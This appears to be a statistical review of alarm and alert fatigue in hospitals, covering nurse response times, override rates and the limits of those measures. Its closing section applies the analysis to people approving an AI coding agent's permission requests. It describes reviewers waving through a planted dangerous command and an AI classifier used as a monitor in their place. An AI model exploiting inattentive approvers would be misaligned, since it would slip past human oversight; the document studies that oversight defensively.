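Other studies have excluded data in ways that cause the same problem. A secondary analysis in *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* excluded response times above 20 seconds as extreme outliers, which left averages of about 2 to 5 seconds. Researchers studying desensitization are looking for those slow responses. *Using a Medical Intranet of Things System to Prevent Bed Falls* excluded alerts that nurses turned off after more than five minutes, but it had a better reason. Observers had seen nurses help the patient first and deal with the alert later, so the logged time was wrong. Still, the rule would also have excluded any response that really did take more than five minutes.

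The standard solution comes from medical research, where patients may leave a study or outlive it. A Kaplan-Meier curve shows the share of patients still alive at each point in time or, here, the share of alarms still unanswered. The formula, as given in *Topology-Informed Survival Analysis of Breast Cancer Patients Using the Mapper Algorithm* (2026), multiplies one factor for each time at which an event occurs:

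*S*(*t*) = (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × … , over all response times up to *t*.

Here *d* is the number of alarms that operators answer at that moment, and *n* is the number still waiting just before. A censored alarm counts in *n* until it is censored.

In an example with ten alarms, the operator answers six, after 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12 minutes. The other four stop unanswered after 4, 4, 6 and 10 minutes.

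| Minutes | Answered | Waiting just before | Share still unanswered afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 1 | 3 | 0.37 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The share of alarms still unanswered first falls below one half at 8 minutes, so the median response time is 8 minutes. Dropping the four censored alarms would give a median of 4 minutes, and counting them as answered when they stopped would give 4.5 minutes. *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis* (2026) warns against both methods because the first discards what is known about the waiting time and the second makes waits look shorter than they are. The end of the curve is unreliable in a sample this small because the last step depends on a single alarm.

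The method assumes that operators would have answered the alarms that stopped as quickly as those that kept sounding. This is doubtful for hospital monitors. If trivial alarms stop sooner and nurses can guess which ones are trivial, the nurses would have answered those later than the rest, and the curve is still too optimistic. A more cautious report would give the shares of alarms answered, stopped unanswered, and still sounding at each point in time.

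If response time is measured to arrival at the bedside, it need not be censored when the alarm ends, because nurses often come after the sound has stopped. In the Dutch unit, half of the low-oxygen alarms lasted 10 seconds or less, while nurses who came within the time limit took a median of 56 seconds. Timing can continue until someone arrives or the recording ends, but an unrelated visit, such as a scheduled feeding an hour later, will eventually be counted as a response. Very long response times are therefore best treated as alarms that got no response.

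### Comparing response times across conditions

A Kaplan-Meier curve describes one group of alarms. To estimate how much exposure, hours on shift or alarm type changes the response time, Bonafide and colleagues used an accelerated failure-time model. In its usual form, it is a regression on the logarithm of the response time *T*:

log *T* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *σε*

Each *x* is a condition, such as the number of hours on shift, each *b* is the size of its effect, and *σε* is random variation. Because the model predicts the logarithm of the response time, a one-unit increase in *x*₁ multiplies the response time by *e* to the power *b*₁. If *b*₁ is 0.14, each additional hour on shift makes responses about 15% longer. The model can also include censored alarms, using only the probability that a response would have taken at least as long as the observed wait.

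A model of response times has to assume a distribution for their random variation. Bonafide and colleagues chose the Weibull distribution, which allows the chance of a response in the next minute to rise or fall as the wait goes on. They found it fitted better than the simpler exponential distribution, in which that chance stays constant.

The model also makes the strong assumption that a condition multiplies every percentile of response time by the same factor. If exposure doubles the median, it should double the 95th percentile too.

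### The first video study

Bonafide and colleagues (2015) recorded 210 hours of video of 36 nurses over 40 sessions, half in intensive care and half on the general ward. Up to six cameras covered the monitor, the patient, and every door and window staff could look in through. The recordings captured 5,070 alarms. For each patient, the researchers counted the nonactionable alarms in the preceding 120 minutes, updating the count every minute.

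The researchers measured response times only for the 1,185 potentially critical alarms that sounded with no clinician in the room. The median response time was 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward. The main analysis excluded alarms from the first two hours of a session, which had no full exposure count, leaving 647. The researchers also dropped 108 alarms because the recording ended before the nurse came back. A survival analysis could have kept these as censored observations, but they made up only 2.1% of all alarms, so dropping them probably had little effect on the results.

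The table gives the time in minutes within which nurses responded to 50, 75, 90 and 95% of the alarms, and the model's estimated response time.

| Nonactionable alarms in the last 120 minutes | Alarms timed | 50% | 75% | 90% | 95% | Modeled time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 18.6 | 25.1 | 2.8 |
| Intensive care, 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 22.5 | 26.0 | 5.3 |
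| Intensive care, 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 | 28.4 | 32.0 | 33.1 | 8.5 |
| Ward, 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 | 17.8 | 25.0 | 28.9 | 7.7 |
| Ward, 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 44.6 | 63.2 | 11.5 |
| Ward, 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 | 57.6 | 63.8 | 69.5 | 15.6 |

The modeled time roughly tripled in intensive care and doubled on the ward. In both units, the lowest exposure group differed statistically significantly from each of the two higher groups, but the higher groups did not differ significantly from each other.

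The median alone can hide slow responses, as the ward figures show. From the lowest to the highest exposure group, the median went from 9.8 to 11.6 to 8.3 minutes, while the 75th percentile rose from 17.8 to 22.4 to 57.6 minutes. The highest exposure group had the lowest median because nurses answered half of its alarms within about 8 minutes, but they left a quarter for nearly an hour or longer. This split resembles the quick and slow clusters that Getty and colleagues found in the laboratory when warnings were often false.

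In intensive care, the pattern was reversed, with the median rising tenfold, from 1.6 to 16.0 minutes, and the 95th percentile rising by only about a third. No single percentile would have been a reliable warning sign in both units, so it is safer to look at the whole curve.

These figures also fit poorly with the model's assumption that exposure lengthens all response times by the same factor. The observed ratio of response times in the highest exposure group to those in the lowest ranged from 1.3 to 10 in intensive care and from 0.8 to 3.2 on the ward, depending on the percentile. The model reduced these to single ratios of about 3 in intensive care and 2 on the ward. The direction of the effect seems right for these data, but the modeled minutes should not be taken literally.

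A more serious problem is that one visit answers every alarm that sounded during the nurse's absence. If a monitor alarms every ten minutes while the nurse is away for an hour, the log gains response times of 60, 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 minutes from one absence. The slowest quarter of the ward's highest exposure group contained only 14 or 15 alarms, which could have come from one or two long absences. The researchers grouped alarms by nurse in their significance test, but they probably still treated alarms that ended with the same visit as separate evidence.

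The sample also favored patients with many alarms, and the researchers filmed only on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. Four of the 36 nurses said they responded faster because of the cameras.

### The larger study that followed

From July 2014 to November 2015, the same group filmed 38 nurses and 100 children on one general medical unit of the hospital. The 551 hours of video captured 11,745 alarms, of which 50 were actionable. The larger sample allowed the researchers to estimate the effect of each factor while holding the others constant, which they couldn't do before.

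The number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours no longer predicted response time. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that other factors did. The figures below are adjusted medians, in minutes.

| Faster responses | Minutes | Slower responses | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 | Any other alarm | 10.4 |
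| Nurse has one patient | 3.5 | Nurse has more than one | 10.6 |
| Nurse has under a year of experience | 4.4 | A year or more | 8.8 |
| Patient on the complex care service | 5.3 | Other patients | 11.1 |
| Patient's earlier alarms had needed intervention | 5.5 | They had not | 10.7 |
| No family in the room | 6.3 | Family present | 11.7 |

Response time also rose by about 15% with each hour of the nurse's shift. Compounded over six hours, that more than doubles it.

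MacMurchy and colleagues describe the two-hour count as a proxy for acute alarm fatigue, but the proxy did not work in the larger study, which makes the first study much weaker evidence of desensitization. The count in 2015 most likely reflected other factors that the researchers could not adjust for. A nurse with several patients may leave one of them alone for longer. The nurse may also have already checked a patient with frequent alarms and found them stable, with family at the bedside who would call for help.

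The second study does not fully refute the first, though, because it included no intensive care patients and so did not directly test the larger of the two effects found in 2015. It also used the broader definition of a response, which counts a look at the central station.

The adjustment may also have removed part of the effect it was meant to test. Nurses responded about twice as fast to a patient whose earlier alarms had needed intervention, much as Bonafide and colleagues had suspected in 2015. If nurses respond more slowly to a child because they have learned that the child's alarms don't mean anything, that is learned distrust, a form of desensitization. A model that holds a patient's history of interventions constant while estimating the effect of the number of alarms mainly tests for habituation or overload. This one showed no sign of either over two hours.

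Neither study could detect an effect that builds up over months, because each session lasted about six hours at most. The closest evidence is that nurses in their first year responded in half the time that more experienced nurses took. The experienced nurses may have been slower because of months of exposure to alarms or because they knew better which alarms could wait, but 38 nurses are too few for much confidence in either explanation.

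Nurses responded to the 50 actionable alarms in under a minute on average, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* Bonafide told HealthDay (2017) that the nurses were "doing a great job predicting which alarms were going to be important". These fast responses are the strongest evidence in either study that a slow average can be harmless, but the evidence may be partly circular because the researchers judged whether an alarm was actionable largely by what staff did. A nurse who arrives quickly may find a low oxygen reading and treat it, which makes the alarm actionable, while a slower nurse may find that the reading has recovered. The definition also included alarms that warranted treatment and got none, which limits the problem, but identifying those alarms depends on the reviewer's judgment.

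Fifty alarms are also too few to reveal rare failures. If nurses left one in a hundred actionable alarms unanswered for half an hour, a sample of 50 would have about a 60% chance of containing no such case (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.6).

### How nurses choose which alarms to answer

Data from the Dutch neonatal unit show this selection in more detail. Joshi and colleagues fixed a small camera to each of ten infants' monitors, pointed at the door, and took a picture every five seconds. Over 2,369 hours, the monitors and ventilators produced 5,967 critical alarms, and the cameras were running for 5,451 of them. Every critical alarm also went to a handheld device the nurse carried.

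The rooms were private, so a nurse outside usually could not see the infant. In a questionnaire, the nurses said they looked at the handheld first and then used other information, such as the infant's background, to decide whether to go to the room. Only 23% said they went straight there, although most considered the majority of critical alarms clinically relevant. They seemed to find alarms informative even when they did not act on them, so a low response rate in such a unit does not mean that nurses have stopped paying attention.

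The odds of a response within 90 seconds depended on the type of alarm. Compared with a low blood oxygen alarm, the odds were 47% higher for a slow heart rate alarm, which nurses rated the most reliable, and 65% lower for a ventilator alarm. The odds also rose by 15% for every 20 seconds that an alarm lasted. Waiting to see whether an alarm persists makes sense when so many stop within seconds, but it delays the response to real problems. Joshi and colleagues cite research linking low-oxygen episodes longer than a minute in very premature infants with later death or disability.

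Differences between infants accounted for 30% of the variation in response. Nurses were less likely to come quickly for infants with chronic lung disease and more likely to do so for those with an acute illness such as a blood infection. The number of alarms can't fully explain these differences. The infant with the most alarms (1,573) had chronic lung disease and the lowest odds of a response, which could reflect desensitization, but the infant with the second most (1,284) had higher than average odds. The study included only ten infants, whom the researchers chose partly because they were likely to produce many alarms, so it is hard to conclude more from it.

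Studies differ on how parents' presence affects response times. Nurses in the Dutch unit more often reported responding faster when parents were in the room, while those in Philadelphia were measurably slower. The Dutch finding comes from a questionnaire, so the results may differ because of how nurses see themselves. Or parents may play different roles in the two hospitals.

### Following one operator over months

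A simple trend line is therefore risky, because an operator's average response time will rise if the ward takes in more patients with chronic illness, if a new monitor adds a type of alarm that nurses trust less, or if the operator moves from one patient to three. The number of alarms may itself have only a small effect. Johansson and colleagues found that the median confirmation time rose by one second for every 128 additional alarms per hour for severe alarms, and for every 4.8 additional alarms per hour for less severe ones. But they modeled only the median, which would have missed the change on the Philadelphia ward, and they did not measure how many alarms each nurse had heard.

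A better approach is to put calendar time into the model next to the other conditions:

log *T* = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × (weeks since the start) + *b*₂ × (hours on shift) + *b*₃ × (recent alarms) + *b*₄ × (other patients) + …

with further terms for the type of alarm and the kind of patient. The coefficient *b*₁ then estimates the gradual change that the other conditions do not explain. If it is 0.02, responses become about 2% longer each week, and a nurse who started at 5 minutes would take about 8.4 after half a year. The model has to treat alarms that ended with the same visit as one group, or it will be far too confident about a trend that rests on a few long absences.

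Monthly Kaplan-Meier curves should accompany the model because it assumes a constant stretch, and they should show actionable alarms separately. Actionable alarms will take a long time to accumulate, since the larger Philadelphia study recorded only one per 11 hours of video across all of its nurses. For the more frequent alarms, a control chart can track the median and the 90th percentile from month to month and flag when either leaves its usual range.

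Adjusting for hours on shift matters most when responses are slowing gradually from week to week. If response times lengthen by 15% with each hour on shift, as they did in Philadelphia, then a roster change that moves a nurse's typical alarm one hour later in the shift lengthens them as much as seven weeks of slowing at 2% a week, and could be mistaken for desensitization.

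## Measuring acknowledgment and acceptance rates

An operator may answer some alarms quickly and never answer the rest, so response times alone are not enough. The usual additional measures are the acknowledgment rate, the share of alarms that an operator marks as seen within a stated time, and the acceptance rate, the share whose advice the operator follows. Researchers who study doctors' on-screen alerts mostly use the acceptance rate or its counterpart, the override rate, which is the share of alerts whose advice the doctor rejects or ignores. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of such alerts. Ten reported acceptance rates and ten reported override rates, but only three reported how many of the overrides were appropriate.

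### Acknowledging, silencing, accepting and acting

Acknowledging an alarm marks it as seen, and silencing it stops the sound. Accepting an alert means agreeing to its advice, usually with a click. Acting means doing something about the condition itself, such as giving oxygen or changing a dose. Logs mostly record clicks and button presses rather than the actions the patient needs. In the death that Philips analyzed, the acknowledgment rate was 100%, although nobody had walked over to the patient.

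*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (Yousefinya, Torabizadeh and colleagues, 2021) measured this gap by observing an Iranian intensive care unit for 100 hours before and 100 hours after workshops on alarm management for its 60 nurses. A response counted as effective only if a nurse checked the alarm, worked out what it meant, and then dealt with the cause or told a doctor. Silencing an alarm without investigating it, responding late, and not responding at all counted as ineffective.

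| | Before the workshops | After the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms in 100 hours | 694 | 522 |
| Alarms that got any response | 396 (57.1%) | 347 (66.5%) |
| Alarms that got an effective response | 270 (38.9%) | 245 (46.9%) |
| Alarms with an ineffective response or none | 424 (61.1%) | 277 (53.1%) |

Before the workshops, someone responded to 57% of the alarms, but only 39% got an effective response. About a third of the responses were therefore of little use to the patient. Some responses came from the cleaning staff, who sometimes silenced alarms that went off while they were working. In a log that doesn't identify who pressed the button, those responses would count as the nurses'.

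The improvement after the workshops is also less clear from the counts than from the percentages. The share of alarms that received an effective response rose by eight percentage points because there were a quarter fewer alarms. The number of effective responses fell from 270 to 245 over the same number of hours. True alarms nearly doubled, from 141 to 262, so the nurses may have had more real problems and dealt with slightly fewer of them.

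Acknowledgment rates are even less informative for pop-up alerts that block the screen until someone clicks, because the software forces the rate to nearly 100%. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* reports that 55% of surveyed physicians admitted dismissing alerts without reading them. A junior doctor interviewed by Newton and colleagues compared it to whack-a-mole. People who approve an AI agent's requests with a click can fall into the same habit.

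A low acknowledgment rate can also be misleading. *Comparison of methods of alert acknowledgement by critical care clinicians* describes an attempt to test whether intensive care clinicians would acknowledge alerts for severe sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) faster in a new electronic system than by text page. There were too few acknowledgments to tell, partly because many of the doctors in training had no interest in using the system. Some of them may have treated the patient promptly without acknowledging the alert.

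### Formulas, denominators and time limits

Each rate is a count divided by the number of alarms for which that response was possible, and most need a time limit.

| Rate | Count | Divided by | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment rate | Alarms the operator marked as seen in time | All alarms that reached the operator | Seconds or minutes, depending on severity |
| Acceptance rate | Alerts whose advice the operator followed | All alerts that gave advice | Long enough to catch late changes and reversals |
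| Override rate | Alerts whose advice the operator did not follow | All alerts that gave advice | The same as for acceptance |
| Action rate | Actionable alarms that the operator acted on in time | All actionable alarms | As long as the condition can safely wait |
| Correct-override rate | Overrides that reviewers judged correct | All overrides they reviewed | None |

The acceptance and override rates add up to 100% only if every alert counts as one or the other. The correct-override rate is a percentage of overrides, not of all alerts, so it can't be subtracted from the override rate. If doctors override 90% of alerts and 80% of those overrides are correct, they have wrongly overridden 18% of all alerts (20% of 90%), not the 10% that subtraction would give.

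A change in how often an alert appears can alter its response rate even if the operator behaves as before. *A Closer Look at the "Right" Format for Clinical Decision Support* describes an on-screen reminder that appeared 1.12 times per patient before a redesign and 4.92 times afterward. Clinicians clicked its link 0.67 times per patient in both periods, so the click rate per appearance fell from about 60% to about 14%. Viewed alone, that drop would look like severe alert fatigue.

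The acceptance rate also depends on how long after each alert responses are counted. McCoy and colleagues at Vanderbilt University reviewed 487 alerts about drugs prescribed to patients with acute kidney injury. According to HealthExec's *JAMIA: High alert overrides, low adherence hinder CDS success*, doctors at first overrode 82% of the alerts but changed or stopped 47% of the drugs within 24 hours. A log of only their first responses would have missed these later changes. Some doctors may have wanted to see another blood test or talk to a colleague before deciding.

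A short time limit for counting repeated orders as overrides made doctors in one study look more compliant than they were. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewed the records behind 382 medication alerts in the emergency department of a Seoul hospital. The log classed 200 alerts as overridden and 182 as not, but many doctors had removed the order when the alert appeared and then entered it again. When the researchers counted any identical order within 48 hours as an override, the total rose to 355, or 92.9%, so at least 155 of the 182 apparent acceptances were overrides. The researchers had deliberately sampled drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share is probably lower for other alerts.

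Some trials check whether doctors sign the orders they accept from alerts. *Protocol for a Single-Arm Pilot Clinical Trial* describes a plan to count the alerts for which a doctor selects an order for naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, but never signs it.

Even a lasting change may have had nothing to do with the alert. *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention* tested alerts suggesting that a diagnosis was missing from a patient's problem list. In the control group, the system logged each alert without showing it. Clinicians added the missing diagnosis in 22.1% of cases with a visible alert and in 2.3% with a hidden one, so nearly all the additions were due to the alert. For the kidney patients, the share of changes due to the alert could be much smaller, since doctors often change such drugs anyway as new test results arrive.

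### What goes with low acceptance in primary care

Ancker and colleagues used acceptance rates to test whether overload or desensitization better explains why clinicians ignore alerts. From January 2010 to June 2013, 112 clinicians at a network of health centers in and around New York City received 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. A reminder counted as accepted if the clinician clicked "accept" or opened the set of orders it recommended. The typical clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders.

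If overload was the problem, acceptance should have been lower among clinicians who had more work, more complex work, or more uninformative alerts. If clinicians were instead becoming desensitized, acceptance of a new reminder should have peaked soon after its launch and then fallen. The researchers could not judge over a million alerts by hand, so they treated an alert as probably uninformative if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient that year. For the typical clinician, these repeats made up 26% of reminders and 32% of drug alerts.

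The 30% drop in acceptance with each additional reminder per visit has a 95% confidence interval of 18 to 40%. Acceptance also fell by 10% for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. That share was above 35% for a quarter of the clinicians and below 16.5% for another quarter, and going from the lower figure to the higher one would reduce acceptance by about a third.

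Acceptance did not consistently fall as a reminder aged, so Ancker and colleagues concluded that complex work and uninformative repeated reminders explain low acceptance better than desensitization does. This interpretation is reasonable, but there are several reasons to be cautious about it.

One explanation is that clinicians have time for only so much in a visit. The typical clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit and accepted about 20%, or 0.64 reminders. One more reminder at a 30% lower acceptance rate gives 4.2 reminders at 14%, or 0.59, so the number accepted per visit hardly changes. If it did not change at all, the acceptance rate would fall by 24%, which is well within the confidence interval. Clinicians may therefore have been just as attentive but lacked the time to act on the extra reminders. This is still overload, but a milder kind than the term "alert fatigue" suggests.

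Overrides could also cause some of the repeats. If accepting a vaccination reminder stops it from appearing, while overriding it brings it back at the next visit, clinicians who override more will receive more repeats. When a clinician had overridden a reminder the first time, the chance of overriding a later repeat was 87.9%, compared with 51.9% after an initial acceptance. This difference could be due to habit or to patients who refuse the vaccine every time.

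The analysis also compared clinicians with one another, not the same clinician on quiet and busy days. A part-time doctor can have few visits in a year and still be rushed in every one, so the lack of an effect for yearly workload is only weak evidence against time pressure. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which does not fit simple overload. Ancker and colleagues suspect an unmeasured difference between patients, such as the number of drugs they took.

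### What six new reminders can show

Ancker and colleagues tested a new reminder for desensitization only if it ran for long enough and appeared at least five times to each of at least ten clinicians. Six reminders qualified, with data from 46 clinicians. Only the flu vaccination reminder showed an early peak followed by a fall. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

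This is decent evidence against a decline that affects most new reminders. If half of all new reminders lost acceptance over time, a sample of six would include at most one of them only about 11% of the time. If a third did, this would happen about 35% of the time, so the sample can't rule out a decline that affects a third of new reminders.

It also could not reliably detect a slow decline. The estimated slopes ranged from +0.16 to −0.34. If these are monthly changes in the logarithm of the acceptance rate, as is usual for this type of model, they range from a 17% rise to a 29% fall per month. A steady fall of 6% per month would halve acceptance in a year, but it would not stand out among slopes that vary this much. The curves were also averages across clinicians, so one clinician's improvement could have hidden another's decline.

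### Two studies that found a decline

Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, found that physicians' response rate to alerts declined by about 6% per month. In their study, 178 physicians received alerts about patients who might be eligible for a clinical trial, and the response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. Ancker and colleagues quote the decline as 2.7% per week, but Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials* gives it as 2.7% every two weeks. The second figure fits the other results much better, because a weekly decline of that size would have left a response rate of about 19%.

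The rate at which physicians referred patients to the trial fell much further, from about 33% to 9%, according to Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations*. Physicians made about two referrals for every three responses at the start, but only about one for every four by the end. Someone tracking only responses would have seen a 30% drop, while the rate of referrals, which the alert was meant to produce, fell by more than 70%.

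It is less clear that desensitization caused the decline. The 178 physicians received only 907 of these alerts, or about five each, one every seven weeks. They seem unlikely to have habituated strongly to such rare alerts, unless habituation carried over from the many other alerts on their screens. The physicians may have lost interest in the trial, or referred their most suitable patients early and had fewer left to refer. The study was part of a randomized trial, but randomization determined who received the alerts, not when, so it does not rule out these explanations for a change over time. Five alerts per physician are also far too few to show whether any individual physician became less responsive.

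Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, had far more data on each doctor. They followed 993 doctors at the Seoul hospital for 18 months after it introduced a new record system in 2016. The system showed medication alerts in the text below an order instead of in a pop-up, and doctors could ignore them without clicking. An alert counted as overridden if the doctor left the dose or drug unchanged. Doctors overrode 61.9% of the 2.7 million alerts.

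The override rate began to rise more steeply at month 12. On average, it was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. For a quarter of doctors, it rose by less than 1.5 points or fell, and for another quarter it rose by more than 9.3 points. The rise was larger among doctors who received more alerts, as would be expected from desensitization. Cha and colleagues suggest that after a year doctors were familiar with the system and perhaps tired of its alerts.

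The timing is odd for habituation, though, which normally weakens a response fastest at the beginning. The rise also appeared across the whole hospital and different types of alert, and the number of alerts increased around the same time. This looks more like a change in the alerts or in hospital practice than like a thousand doctors habituating separately. The researchers knew of no major change to the system, but its drug database received monthly updates.

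The log may also have recorded a change in how doctors entered orders rather than in what patients received. Park's later review at the same hospital showed how often doctors deleted an order after an alert and then re-entered it. If doctors gradually stopped doing this and overrode the alert instead, logged overrides would rise while prescriptions stayed the same. Cha and colleagues did not check for repeated orders, so they could not have noticed this.

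### Floor effects

Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians in New York accepted less than 1% of drug alerts, and in every year the median clinician's acceptance rate rounded to 0.0%. Acceptance was already so low that a further decline would have been almost impossible to see, which statisticians call a floor effect.

Suppose a clinician receives 1,000 drug alerts a year and accepts 0.3% of them, or three. If the clinician becomes half as likely to accept an alert, the expected number falls to 1.5. But a clinician who has not changed would accept one or none in about a fifth of years by chance. With 4,000 reminders a year and an acceptance rate of 20%, the same change would reduce the number accepted from 800 to 400, which would be obvious in the log.

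Low acceptance rates also make small absolute differences look large as ratios. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug alerts and physicians 0.2%, which Ancker and colleagues report as a more than fourfold difference after adjustment. The difference may be real, but it is seven more acceptances per 1,000 alerts. In the same data, repeats had about as large an effect on drug alerts as on reminders, but the effect on drug alerts was no longer statistically significant after adjustment. The researchers attribute this to a floor effect, since acceptance was already close to zero.

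A floor effect can hide desensitization that has already happened. If clinicians stopped reading drug alerts years ago, their acceptance rate will stay near zero, with no decline to detect. Pop-ups that require a click create a ceiling effect, because the acknowledgment rate stays at 100% even when nobody reads them.

### When an override is correct

A doctor may renew two interacting drugs because the patient has taken them together for years without trouble. The interaction alert is accurate, but the doctor is probably right to override it. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Where reviewers checked the overrides, they judged 29.4% to 100% of them appropriate. The most common reasons doctors gave were that they would monitor the patient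 or that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

The share of overrides that were appropriate depended heavily on the type of alert. It was 63.4 to 100% for drug allergies and 0 to 95% for drug interactions. With such a spread, one can infer almost nothing about safety from an override rate alone. However, the five studies that looked at harm from drugs all found more of it after inappropriate overrides.

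Even providers with high override rates are often right to override an alert, so the rate alone doesn't show which decisions were dangerous. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* describes a review of eight overrides by each of the 62 primary care providers with the highest override rates for drug-interaction alerts. Reviewers considered 68.2% of the 496 overrides appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

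The reasons doctors enter for overriding an alert are not a reliable substitute for review. One doctor told Newton and colleagues that nobody had explained how to respond to the alerts, so the doctor picked an answer that seemed to make sense. Other doctors said that an alert they quickly overrode could still be useful because it made them think about the issue, but such alerts are logged as failures.

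Park and colleagues reviewed both the alerts and the responses, which shows why the denominator is so important here.

| | Doctor followed the alert | Doctor overrode the alert | Reviewers could not judge the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert relevant to the patient (28) | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Alert not relevant (354) | 8 | 340 | 6 |

The reviewers judged 92.4% of the responses appropriate, including 340 of the 355 overrides. But a doctor who overrode every alert without reading it would have been right 92.7% of the time, because 354 of the alerts were irrelevant. When nearly all alerts are irrelevant, a high share of appropriate responses can't distinguish good judgment from complete neglect. Responses to the relevant alerts can show the difference, and doctors overrode more than half of those alerts.

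Because only 28 alerts were relevant, the share that doctors followed could be anywhere from about 30% to 64%. The reviewers also often disagreed about whether a response was appropriate. Their agreement score (kappa) was 0.28, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after adjusting for other influences. They describe this as a hypothesis that still needs testing. The measure is better than tracking raw overrides, but if most alerts are irrelevant, it would work only if the response rate for relevant alerts were calculated separately. At the 7.3% relevance Park and colleagues found, reviewers would have to read nearly 1,400 of a doctor's alerts to collect 100 relevant ones.

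## Approval rates when people supervise AI agents

The approval rate is the share of an AI agent's requests or submitted work that a human reviewer lets through. Careless clicking raises it, because a programmer whose agent has stopped to ask permission can get on with the work by saying yes, just as a doctor can get on with a prescription by dismissing a drug alert unread. A supervisor who watches only for fewer and slower responses would miss this carelessness.

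### What happens when an agent asks permission

Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software on a programmer's computer. Until August 2026, it asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes. When it asks, it shows the proposed command, and the user can allow it once, tell the program to stop asking about commands of that kind, or refuse. On several plans, a second AI model now checks each action by default instead.

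An alarm sounds because a device has detected a possible problem, while an approval request appears because the agent's next action is a type that needs permission, whether or not anything is wrong with it. They also differ in what happens if the operator does nothing.

| | Bedside alarm | Approval request |
|---|---|---|
| Why it appears | A reading has left its set range | The next action needs permission |
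| If the operator does nothing | The nurse's other work continues | The agent waits |
| Easiest response | Ignore it | Approve it |
| Likely sign of desensitization | Fewer and later responses | More and faster approvals |
| Harmless cause of the same sign | More alarms that can wait | More requests that deserve approval |

Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for people who stop paying close attention to what they approve. Like "alarm fatigue", it covers several causes. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something" and said this defeated the purpose of a faster tool. Another said there were too many requests to go through. The first complaint is about interruption and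 the second about overload, neither of which requires habituation.

In the survey, 47.7% of respondents said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default (people could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher, since people were reporting on themselves. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. If that is true, many of them save their attention for riskier requests, much as the nurses in the Dutch neonatal unit did, and a quick approval of a harmless command is not a concern.

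### What a 93% approval rate can mean

Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This sounds like rubber-stamping, but the figure fits very different kinds of reviewer. Here are three who each approve 930 out of 1,000 requests:

| Reviewer | Requests that should be refused | Of these, stopped | Of these, let through | Good requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
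| A | 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 10 | 70 |

Reviewer A is perfect. B catches every bad request but also turns down some good ones, perhaps because B would have done the job differently. C refuses more good requests than B and misses everything that matters. In general, if *b* is the share of requests that should be refused, *f* the share of good requests that the reviewer refuses, and *m* the share of bad requests that the reviewer lets through, then

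approval rate = (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*) + *b* × *m*.

The approval rate alone can't determine what share of requests are bad, how many of those the reviewer catches, or how often the reviewer refuses good requests. It also changes little when a reviewer stops paying attention. If 1% of requests are bad, a reviewer who goes from catching all of them to catching none raises the approval rate by one percentage point. A slight increase in how often the reviewer refuses good requests would hide that change.

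A newer figure has the same problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts approvals at 97%, so refusals had fallen from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less attentive, the agent's requests may have improved, or the mix of users and prompts may have changed. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a task, and takes this as a sign that they examine plans more closely than single commands. This may well be right, but people may also reject a plan just to ask for changes, so the two rejection rates aren't directly comparable as measures of attention.

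An experiment in the same post provides better evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in what they knew was a coding study, but didn't tell them which behavior it would measure. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Because the right answer was known in advance, the 86.4% of bad requests that testers let through is a direct measure of *m*. The AI model that Anthropic offers as a replacement for manual approval blocked 89% of the same commands.

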